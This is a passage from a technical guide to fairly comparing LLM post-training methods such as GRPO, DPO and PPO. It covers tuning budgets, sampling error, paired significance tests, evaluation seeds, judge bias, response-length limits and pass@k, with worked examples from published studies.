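GRPO's group size affects how much compute each prompt takes and the chance that it gives no training signal. The clipping range matters when a batch of rollouts is used for more than one update. GRPO also normalizes its loss in two ways that researchers sometimes change. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards favours prompts with lopsided results. The deviation is 0.33 when one rollout in eight is right and 0.5 when four are, so the division boosts the first group 1.5 times as much as the second. Dividing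 by response length gives each token in a 2,000-token answer a quarter of the weight it would have in a 500-token answer, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

### How the number of trials can change the winner

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, in *Show Your Work* (2019), proposed reporting the best score a researcher should expect after $n$ random trials, where each trial uses settings drawn at random from a stated range. Suppose $F(v)$ is the share of trials that score $v$ or less, and $F(v^-)$ is the share that score strictly less than $v$. All of $n$ independent trials score $v$ or less with probability $F(v)^n$, so the best of them is exactly $v$ with probability $F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

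$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }n]=\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n\big].$$

Suppose a researcher runs ten random trials each of a steady method and a sensitive one. The steady method scores 60% in five trials and 64% in the other five. The sensitive method scores 40% in five, 60% in three and 70% in two. With four trials, the sensitive method's best score is 70% with probability $1-0.8^4=0.59$, 60% with probability $0.8^4-0.5^4=0.35$, and 40% with probability 0.06. Its expected best score is therefore 64.7%.

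| Trials per method | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| 4 | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 68.2% |

The steady method is ahead with up to three trials each, and the sensitive one is ahead with four or more. Unequal tuning can put either method ahead. Giving the steady method eight trials and the sensitive one two would put the steady method ahead by 5.4 points, while the opposite allocation would put it behind by 5.2.

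The formula is less reliable when $n$ is close to the number of trials run. It assumes trials are drawn with replacement, and ten draws from ten trials will miss the single best trial 35% of the time. A researcher who wants to report the expected best of eight should therefore run considerably more than eight trials.

### Four tuning policies

**Published defaults.** Running each method with its published settings shows what the many users who never tune can expect, which makes it a useful answer to the recipe question. But somebody else tuned those defaults, often for another task, and one method's defaults may suit the new task better than another's.

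Fang and colleagues compared a GRPO recipe that practitioners had developed on other tasks, such as mathematics, with the best of eight random-search trials, using a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The recipe scored higher on biomedical questions (39.0% against 37.6%) but lower on chemistry (33.0% against 39.4%) and general science (53.2% against 55.8%). The untrained model scored 53.6% on general science. Small gaps here could be chance, but a default that leaves the model no better than before isn't a fair test of GRPO.

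A default can also fail badly on unfamiliar data. In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026) searched for the best base model and settings for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on medical questions. They held out each of ten training datasets in turn and reused the configuration that had done best on the others. The reused configurations averaged 52.9% accuracy, against 36.2% for random ones. On another dataset, drawn from Spanish medical exams, the reused configuration scored 18.1%, while random ones averaged 45.2%.

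**Giving each method the same number of trials** supports a claim such as "after eight trials each, GRPO scored higher than DPO". It favours methods whose trials use more compute, because the count ignores compute. It also favours methods that perform well over most of the search range, because eight random trials have only a 34% chance of including a configuration from the best 5% of the range. A 90% chance requires 45 trials.

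Methods given the same number of trials can also be tuned to different degrees. On general science, Fang and colleagues' random search varied eight settings and reached 55.8%, while eight trials of a grid search over learning rate and LoRA size reached 53.0%. On biomedical questions, the grid search did better, at 39.0% against 37.6%. A researcher who knows DPO well may pick a narrow range around good values and gain more from eight DPO trials than from eight PPO trials over a wide range. A report should therefore give the search ranges as well as the number of trials.

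**Equal tuning compute** suits someone whose compute budget has to cover both tuning and training, and it favours methods whose trials use little compute. In the FLOP example above, a GRPO prompt took five times the compute of a DPO pair, so ten DPO trials use as much as two GRPO trials on the same number of prompts. If DPO were the steady method in the table and GRPO the sensitive one, equal compute would give DPO 64.0% and GRPO 58.6%. With ten trials each, GRPO would reach 68.9%. The equal-compute result is the better guide for someone with a small budget, and the equal-trials result is better for someone who can tune thoroughly or reuse the settings many times. Equal compute can mislead readers who take a loss after two trials as a limit of the method.

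**Tuning only the expected loser.** A researcher who expects GRPO to beat DPO can save compute by tuning DPO and leaving GRPO at its defaults. If DPO still loses, this is strong evidence that GRPO is better on that task, because tuning GRPO should only widen the gap. A DPO win is hard to interpret, since GRPO might have won with equal tuning.

### How tuning changed PPO's results

In early 2024, many of the strongest results on academic benchmarks came from DPO, and PPO was expected to do worse. Xu and colleagues suspected that poor PPO implementations were partly responsible. They started with a batch size of 64, then cumulatively added advantage normalization, a larger batch (512 rollouts in their standard setup), and a reference model that slowly followed the policy instead of staying frozen.

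They tested these changes on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContests, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the last column shows the share solved within 1,000.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
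|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With a larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO scored 34.2%. It beat the basic version of PPO by 16 points but lost to the improved version by 10, so the changes to PPO decided which method won. Those changes made little difference in dialogue, where even basic PPO scored higher than DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678). GPT-4 rated the final PPO response better on 42 of 100 dialogue prompts and the final DPO response better on 30.

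The gap was widest on CodeContests. When each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the starting model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's low scores to a mismatch between its training pairs and the programs the policy itself writes. This is plausible, since ordinary DPO's pairs came from solutions supplied with the dataset. But a method that scores below its starting model also needs more tuning, because a learning rate of zero would have kept the score at 15.2%.

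Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and later a few values of $\beta$, but they don't report trying another learning rate. They mention choosing checkpoints by validation score for PPO but not for DPO. Their results show that a weak implementation can make PPO look much worse than it is, but not that PPO would beat an equally well-tuned DPO. The result also may not apply to small models. With the seven-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored 29.4% on introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the starting model.

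### Searching many configurations

Later benchmarks spread the tuning across many more methods. *Back-to-Basics Revisited* swept the settings of 16 algorithms, and *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 in 3,500 runs, or about 206 runs per algorithm before dividing them among tasks, rewards and settings. A search of this size makes it less likely that an algorithm loses because of one bad learning rate. But Spangher and colleagues used a single model scale, so their ranking may not hold for smaller or larger models.

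Vattikonda and colleagues studied the settings themselves. They trained 1,370 configurations, varying ten settings together. Varying them together matters because a new batch size may need a new learning rate, and changing one setting at a time would miss this. Repeating every configuration would have cost too much, so they resampled the finished runs:

1. Draw a new collection of runs at random with replacement, giving extra weight to values that the search had tried less often.
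2. Find the best run in the collection and record its value for the setting under study, such as a batch size of 512.
3. Record the best score among the runs with each value, so that every value is judged alongside the other settings that suit it.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often each value wins.

They did this for GRPO runs from three starting points: the original eight-billion-parameter model and two versions with increasing amounts of supervised fine-tuning. A sampling temperature of 0.25 worked best for all three, and a batch size of 512 was a safe choice. Other settings depended on the starting point, so a GRPO default can suit one checkpoint of a model and not another. PPO-style probability ratios and clipping hurt models with little or no fine-tuning but could help stabilize those with more. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation became less useful as fine-tuning increased.

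The method can't assess combinations that nobody ran, as Vattikonda and colleagues acknowledge. They also call the resampled estimate of the best score unbiased, which is too strong. A resample can never contain a score higher than the best one observed, and one lucky run can have the top score in many resamples, which favors the values it used.

Their comparison of supervised fine-tuning with GRPO shows another way to balance the effort. The fine-tuning run they used was in the top tenth of its trials, so they averaged the best two of ten GRPO runs to apply similar selection. The match is approximate, because the best two of ten fall at about the 86th percentile on average, but it is still much fairer than comparing a selected run with an average one.

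### Tuning on short runs and small models

Tuning with full-length runs takes a lot of compute. Fang and colleagues' random and grid searches, with eight trials each, took about 4,500 to 16,800 GPU-hours. A common way to save compute is to tune on shortened runs and train only the chosen configuration in full.

Chwa and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They stopped the shortened trials halfway through supervised fine-tuning, then used a predictor trained on earlier experiments to estimate the score after reinforcement learning. The table compares random search with SMAC, TPE and RGPE, three methods that use past results to choose the next trial. Scores are averages for the chosen configuration after full training, and the GPU-hours include that training.

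| Search method | Shortened trials | GPU-hours | Full trials | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 51.0% | 6.2 | 57.3% | 61.7 |
| SMAC | 51.1% | 6.0 | 59.0% | 65.7 |
| TPE | 53.9% | 6.0 | 58.8% | 65.2 |
| RGPE | 53.4% | 9.0 | 59.9% | 75.6 |

Shortened trials used about a tenth of the compute and lost five to eight points. The predictor put 76% of configuration pairs in the right order. The paper's own system, AutoPipe, combined shortened trials with a ranking learned from earlier runs and reached 59.4% in 9.5 GPU-hours, not counting the earlier runs. All these trials shortened the fine-tuning stage, so they are only indirect evidence about short GRPO runs.

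Short trials are most likely to mislead about settings whose effects change over time. They favour high learning rates, because a policy with few updates needs large ones to improve much, but the same rates may cause a collapse later. They also reveal little about the KL penalty. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so at first the penalty is close to zero whatever its weight.

Small models can mislead in a similar way. Doubling GRPO's group size leaves noticeably fewer groups without a signal if a small model rarely solves the prompts, but changes almost nothing if a larger model solves them half the time. The extra rollouts might therefore be worth the compute only on the small model. A recipe may not even run at another size. The one Fang and colleagues tested ran out of memory on an eight-billion-parameter model.

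It is safer to use short runs only to eliminate poor settings. The researcher then trains the best three configurations from each arm at full length on the intended model and picks the one with the highest validation score in each arm. If the three rank differently than they did in the short runs, the short runs may have eliminated good settings too. Each arm should get the same number of full-length finalists, or the same compute for them if the tuning policy equalizes compute.

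### Best settings at the edge of the search range

If the best value in a hyperparameter search is the highest or lowest one tried, a value outside the range might work better. Vattikonda and colleagues found that a discount rate of around 0.5 worked best for heavily fine-tuned models, but 0.5 was the lowest value in their search. Xu and colleagues got their best DPO result on APPS at $\beta=0.05$, also the lowest value they tried, though the three DPO scores in that test were within 0.6 points of each other, so the trend may be noise.

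The range should be extended until the best value has a worse one on each side, with the extra trials counted towards the arm's tuning budget. Some edges are unavoidable, since a discount rate can't exceed 1 and memory limits the batch size. An unresolved edge matters most in the losing arm, where a few more trials might have changed the result, whereas in the winning arm it usually means only that the lead could have been larger.

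## How many test questions and answers a comparison needs

The test score of each arm's final policy depends partly on which questions are in the test and which answers the policy happens to generate. Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a finite set of questions and answers. It doesn't include how much the score would change if the researcher trained the policy again with a new seed.

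### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Suppose the policy answers each of $n$ questions once and scores 1 or 0 on each, with a true accuracy of $p$ over the whole population. The square of a 0-or-1 score is the score itself, so its variance is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, and taking the mean divides their sum by $n^2$. The standard error of the accuracy is therefore

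$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a policy solves half of 200 questions, the standard error of its accuracy is 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 43% to 57%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

For two arms tested independently, the variances add again, so $\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$. Suppose a GRPO arm scores 62% and a DPO arm 56%, each on 200 questions. Their standard errors are 3.4 and 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points. The six-point gap is 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good arms would show a gap at least this large 22% of the time.

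### Planning for a five-point gap

The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a design would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Statisticians call this probability the power of the design. By the usual 5% convention, a researcher reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. To pass the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for the number of questions gives

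$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2}.$$

Near 50% accuracy, each product $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25, so detecting a five-point gap takes $7.85\times0.5/0.05^2\approx1{,}570$ questions per arm. A 2.5-point gap takes about 6,280. With 200 questions per arm, the smallest detectable gap is 14 points, larger than most of the gaps between methods in the studies described so far.

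### Comparing the arms question by question

That calculation treats the arms as if they had answered different questions. Usually they answer the same ones, and much of the luck then affects both: a hard set of questions lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them alone. Miller's paired standard error takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}.$$

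Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two arms' scores on each question. Suppose the GRPO and DPO arms answered the same 200 questions. Both were right on 104, both were wrong on 68, only GRPO was right on 20, and only DPO was right on 8. The scores are still 62% and 56%, but the correlation between $s_A$ and $s_B$ is 0.72, which reduces the standard error of the gap from 4.9 points to 2.6.

An exact test needs only the 28 questions on which the arms disagreed. If neither arm were better, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 is

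$$2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\frac{1}{2^{28}}\approx0.036.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The difference between the scores was weak evidence when they were treated as independent, but it now passes the usual 5% threshold. The estimate is still rough, since the 95% interval for the gap is about 1 to 11 points. If the true gap were six points and the arms disagreed this often, a repeat with 200 new questions would detect it about 63% of the time.

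Pairing helps more when the arms disagree less often. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the questions, the variance of the per-question difference is $d-\delta^2$, which replaces the bracket in the formula for $n$. The table gives the smallest detectable difference in percentage points, at 80% power and near 50% accuracy.

| Questions | Independent arms | Paired, disagree on 30% | Paired, disagree on 14% |
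|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| 1,570 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

With 14% disagreement, detecting a five-point gap takes about 430 questions instead of 1,570. Arms that start from the same model probably agree on many questions, but a researcher can't know the disagreement rate in advance and should estimate it from a pilot run. Pairing also requires each arm's score on each question. Published results seldom include these scores, so a comparison with another paper's result usually has to use the larger, unpaired error. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that computes confidence intervals and significance tests from the per-question table that evaluation software already saves. It also re-analyses a public comparison of many models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction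 for the number of comparisons.

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems, each translated into ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. Grouping the translations of each problem in the calculation raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same applies to a home-made test with ten versions of the pencil problem that differ only in their numbers.

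### Why normal approximations fail on small tests

The 1.96 standard errors come from the normal distribution, which describes an average well when the sample is large. Miller recommends using them for tests with many questions. With only 30 questions, the resulting interval can be badly wrong, especially when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A policy that gets all 30 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval would run from 100% to 100%. If the true accuracy is 90%, a 95% interval calculated this way from 30 questions contains it only 81% of the time.

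Wilson's interval is a simple replacement. With $\hat p$ as the measured accuracy and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Thirty right answers out of 30 then give an interval from 89% to 100%. When the true accuracy is 90%, intervals computed this way from 30 questions contain it 97% of the time. To compare two arms with one answer per question, the exact paired test is valid for any number of questions, but a small question set needs a large gap to reach $p < 0.05$. If one arm is right on five questions that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens, the $p$-value is 0.06. With six such questions it is 0.03, so on 30 questions the better arm has to lead by at least 20 percentage points.

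### More questions or more answers

Researchers often try to make up for a short test by sampling many answers to each question. This removes only part of the error. If $x$ is the policy's true success rate on a question and each question gets $K$ answers, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

The first term is the variance from the choice of test questions. The second is the variance from sampling the policy's answers, and it is the only one that shrinks as $K$ grows. Miller works through a case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\mathrm{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]=1/6$. In that case, going from one answer per question to two removes a third of the total variance, going to four removes half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

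The table applies this case to a budget of 960 answers.

| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 5.4 |
| 120 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 240 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 960 | 1 | 1.6 |

Unlimited answers to 30 questions would still leave an error of 5.3 points, the same as one answer to each of 90 questions. Repeated answers are worth the compute mainly when no more suitable questions are available. Treating 32 answers to each of 30 questions as 960 independent observations would understate the error as 1.6 points instead of 5.4.

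Repetition helps more in a paired comparison because the difficulty of each question largely cancels, and the first term becomes the variance across questions of the *gap* in success rates. This term can still dominate. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. Their method, CANON, samples 32 solutions to an unlabelled problem, finds the majority answer, and trains the model to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes a solution with that answer. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME without using the answers, then tested it on the same problems with 32 answers to each.

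Accuracy rose by 12.1 points. Re-testing with three evaluation seeds, which change only the sampled answers, gave standard deviations of 1.2 points for the trained model and 0.8 for the starting model. Resampling the questions showed much more uncertainty, with a 95% interval for the gain of 5.3 to 19.8 points, or a standard error of about 3.7. By these figures, sampling of answers accounts for only about 15% of the variance. Unlimited answers to the same questions would have narrowed the interval from 14.5 points wide to about 13.

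The spread between evaluation seeds is enough to report for a claim about those 30 problems, but a claim about competition problems in general needs the wider interval.

Miller advises against reducing the spread between seeds by setting the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the policy picks tokens, to zero. The spread almost disappears because the policy gives nearly the same answer every time, but the scores themselves can change. If success rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a zero temperature turns every rate above one half into certain success and every other rate into certain failure, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. If the rates are instead spread between one third and 1, the expected score also rises, from 67% to 75%, with the same model. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* that, at temperature zero, a single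 training step could turn a right answer into a wrong one. A small comparison should therefore test at the temperature its users will choose, and average over several answers if it can.

### Evaluation seeds on AIME'24 and AMC'23

Small reasoning studies often test on problems from the mathematics competitions AIME'24, which has 30 problems, or AMC'23, which comes in versions of 40 and 83 problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 evaluation seeds each. One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 points on their 40-problem version of AMC'23.

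They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points, but answer sampling alone can't produce 15. With one independent answer to each of 30 questions, the standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, and it reaches that only if the policy solves every problem exactly half the time. Their main results, from ten seeds per model, show standard deviations mostly between 2 and 8 points on AIME'24, so the larger figures may be the range from the lowest-scoring seed to the highest. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is enough to decide many published comparisons, because the gap between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, even with the same questions and no retraining.

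Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-tested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds. Three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%. DeepScaleR reached 37.0% and was the only one of these models to improve significantly across the range of tests. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME'24 but 4.7 on AIME'25. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such differences as overfitting to the older test, but with only 30 problems in each year, this one could also be chance.

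They recommend at least ten seeds on tests of this size. Mu and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation of DeepScaleR four times and recorded the largest gap between the four averages. On AIME'24, the gap was 6.7 points with four runs per average and 0.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, it was already 0.8 points with four runs. The two 0.8-point gaps come from about the same number of answers per average, 1,920 on AIME'24 and 2,000 on MATH-500, but the MATH-500 score also covers 500 different questions.

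Mu and colleagues trace the instability to questions that a model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. These made up 40% of AIME'24, 22% of AMC'23 and 7% of MATH-500. This fits the variance formula, because $x(1-x)$ is largest when $x$ is one half.

Later measurements show an effect of similar size. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check its own reasoning at every step. Over 16 evaluation seeds with eight answers per question, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME'24 and 0.9 on AMC'23. Four times as many answers should halve the standard deviation, and Gkountouras and colleagues did find values of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME'24 with 32 answers. In principle, these values should carry over to other small models with similar accuracy, whatever the training method.

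Some variation in scores comes from the test setup rather than sampling. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw one model's AIME'24 score vary by up to eight points between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Another model scored 22.2% in one evaluation framework and 17.7% in a second. Testing every arm on the same machine with the same software removes most of this variation from the comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues also suggest using each model's best temperature, which is fair if the researcher chooses it on separate validation questions, as with checkpoints.

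Small tests can be misleading outside mathematics too. Verma mentions an evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it from 36 samples to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error with 36 questions is 8.3 percentage points.

### Rare failures

For failures that should almost never happen, such as unsafe answers, a clean result says less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, a test of $n$ independent prompts shows no failures with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

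$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 prompts with no unsafe answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Comparing two arms takes more prompts than testing one. If one arm fails on none of 100 prompts and the other fails on three, Fisher's exact test for independent groups gives a $p$-value of 0.25. The second arm would need six failures for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Distinguishing true failure rates of 1% and 3% with 80% power takes about 770 prompts per arm.

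Sampling ten answers to each of 100 prompts is a poor substitute for sampling one answer to each of 1,000 prompts. A model may fail almost every time on a few unusual prompts and never on the rest, so sampling more answers to the same 100 prompts could miss those failures entirely. Repeated sampling does help find failures that occur occasionally on ordinary prompts. A comparison that checks safety after training on mathematics should therefore report the number of different prompts as well as the number of answers.

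### Win rates from a judge

When no checker can mark the responses, a person or a judge model reads one from each arm and picks the better one. This gives a win rate, and the same paired test gives its sampling error. In the PPO study by Xu, Fu and colleagues, GPT-4 picked PPO's response on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 30. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time, so the result is compatible with no difference.

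The other 28 prompts are ties, and PPO's win rate depends on how the researcher counts them. It is 42% of all prompts, 58% if the ties are dropped, and 56% if each tie counts as half a win. All three rates are legitimate, but they aren't comparable, so a report should give the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

A judge also makes mistakes. If it picks the worse response with probability $e$, regardless of which arm produced it, a true win rate $w$ becomes

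$$w(1-e)+(1-w)e=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

With a random error rate of $e=0.1$, a true rate of 60% appears as 58%. The gap from 50% is smaller, so detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many prompts. With $e=0.2$, it takes about 2.8 times as many. Random mistakes therefore make real differences harder to detect but don't create false ones.

Systematic mistakes by the judge are worse, because testing more prompts only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Suppose two arms are equally good, but one writes the longer response to 80% of prompts, and the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. That arm's win rate will be $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=56\%$. Post-training methods can change response length by different amounts, so this bias can distort a comparison between them. Researchers can compute the win rate separately for pairs of similar length, and show the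 judge each pair in both orders in case it favours the response it reads first.

Changing the judge can also change the results. To validate their automatic marking, Xu, Lan and colleagues had GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 judge more than 60,000 steps from solutions to AIME'24 problems. The judges agreed on 88% of the steps, but GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% as wrong and Claude marked 10.1%. Yet a combined score for how well the trained model had judged its own steps was almost the same with either judge, at 71.0% and 71.4%. A ranking may therefore stay the same under a different judge even when the absolute figures change. Researchers can check this by having a second judge, or a person, mark a random sample from each arm.

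### Response-length limits

Every test sets a maximum response length, and a response that hits the limit before stating its answer normally counts as wrong, so the limit favours an arm whose model has learned to finish early. Mu and colleagues trained two distilled reasoning models with GRPO, sampling at most 8,192 tokens per rollout, and tested them on AIME'24 with limits of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. Each score in the table is an average of 64 runs.

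| Model | Test limit | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 32K | 28.8% | 36.4% | +7.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 8K | 19.2% | 32.0% | +12.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | 32K | 55.3% | 54.4% | −0.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | 8K | 39.3% | 51.7% | +12.4 |

Whether GRPO appears to have helped the larger, 7-billion-parameter model at all depends on the token limit used in testing. GRPO training rewarded answers that fit within 8,192 tokens, and the starting model had no such training. The result at this limit is evidence that GRPO improved accuracy within it, which is useful to someone who pays for every token, but it doesn't show that the model became able to solve more problems.

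Gkountouras and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. On AMC'23, with a limit of 4,608 tokens, GRPO scored 79.6% after 180 steps and CANON 76.5%. When they lowered the limit to 3,072 tokens, GRPO scored 74.9% and CANON 69.2%, so GRPO's lead grew from 3.1 points to 5.7. GRPO had trained with a limit of 3,072 tokens and CANON with 4,608, which may explain the change.

A DPO arm has no rollout limit during training and may have learned from long stored responses, so a short test limit could put it at a similar disadvantage to GRPO. Testing at two limits would reveal this. A report should also give the share of responses that hit the limit in each arm, since truncation can affect both what the arms learn and how they score.

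### Extracting the answer

The test program also has to find the answer within the response. Suppose a policy solves the pencil problem and ends with "Mia has 69 pencils left after giving away 15." A program that takes the last number reads 15 and marks the response wrong. A GRPO arm trained with the same rule has learned to put its answer last, but training a DPO arm on chat preferences doesn't teach this habit, so the GRPO arm could score higher without being better at arithmetic.

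Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend grading answers with a program that accepts equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, rather than requiring an exact text match. The prompt should specify the answer format for every arm. They also found that instruction-tuned models scored lower without the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message, so each arm needs the template that suits it. Reading 50 responses marked wrong from each arm is a quick way to check whether the program rejects correct answers more often in one arm than in the others.

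Responses with no readable answer should stay in the total. If an arm gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 unfinished ones, its accuracy is 60%, but dropping the unfinished responses raises it to 75%. Xu, Lan and colleagues faced this problem when they scored models' judgments of their own final answers. On AIME'24, they could extract a judgment from only 26% of responses after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 52% after reinforcement learning. They scored only the readable responses, so each version's score covers a different selection of responses. They acknowledge that versions with similar shares of readable responses are fairer to compare.

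### pass@1 and pass@k

The scores so far have mostly been pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over questions. Sampling several answers per question and averaging them gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a researcher samples $m\ge k$ answers to a question and $c$ of them are right, an unbiased estimate is

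$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{m-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. Every possible set has the same distribution as a fresh sample of $k$ answers, so averaging over all of them gives an unbiased estimate. With two correct answers out of eight, pass@4 is $1-15/70=79\%$. Putting the observed rate of 25% into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives only 68%, and this simpler estimate is too low on average.

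Sampling more than $k$ answers per question makes the pass@$k$ estimate steadier, because with $m=k$ each question contributes only a 0 or a 1. Xu, Lan and colleagues computed pass@8 from eight answers, and its standard deviation across evaluation seeds on AIME'24 was 5.5 points, nearly three times that of pass@1.

Pass@1 and pass@8 can favour different arms. A policy that always solves half the questions and never solves the others scores 50% on both. One that solves every question 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. The first policy is better for someone who will read a single answer. The second is better for someone who has a checker that can pick the right answer out of eight, or who plans further training and needs the policy to succeed occasionally on as many problems as possible.

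A gain in pass@1 alone therefore supports the claim that a method made the policy more reliable, but not that the policy can now solve new problems. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR beat its starting model on AIME'24 by 9.0 points on pass@1 but only 0.2 on pass@10. Most of the pass@1 gain came from problems the starting model could already solve within ten attempts. The pattern was weaker on AIME'25, where the gains were 4.4 and 2.2 points.

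Gkountouras and colleagues found a more lasting gain for CANON on the 83 problems of AMC'23, where it beat its starting model by 11.1 points on pass@1 and 7.3 points on pass@64. The pass@64 gap is six problems. If CANON solved six problems that the starting model missed and missed none that it solved, the exact paired test gives a $p$-value of 0.03, but with seven gained and one lost it gives 0.07.

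## Repeated training runs and many comparisons at once

A large enough test can show that one policy is better than another, but it can't show that one method is better than another. Each policy comes from a single training run, and a second run of the same method would have produced a different policy with a different score. The training seed sets the data order and the sampling in a run, so a new seed gives an independent repeat. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a method's score between such repeats. If each arm has $n$ runs, the variance of the gap between the two average scores is

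$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_A-\bar Y_B)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}},$$

where the last term comes from the finite set of test questions. Adding questions shrinks only that term.

Suppose a GRPO policy scores 62% and a DPO policy scores 59% on a test with unlimited questions. The GRPO policy is certainly better on questions of that kind. But if $\sigma$ is two points for both methods, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and equally good methods would differ by at least three points 29% of the time. If $\sigma$ is five points, that figure rises to 67%.

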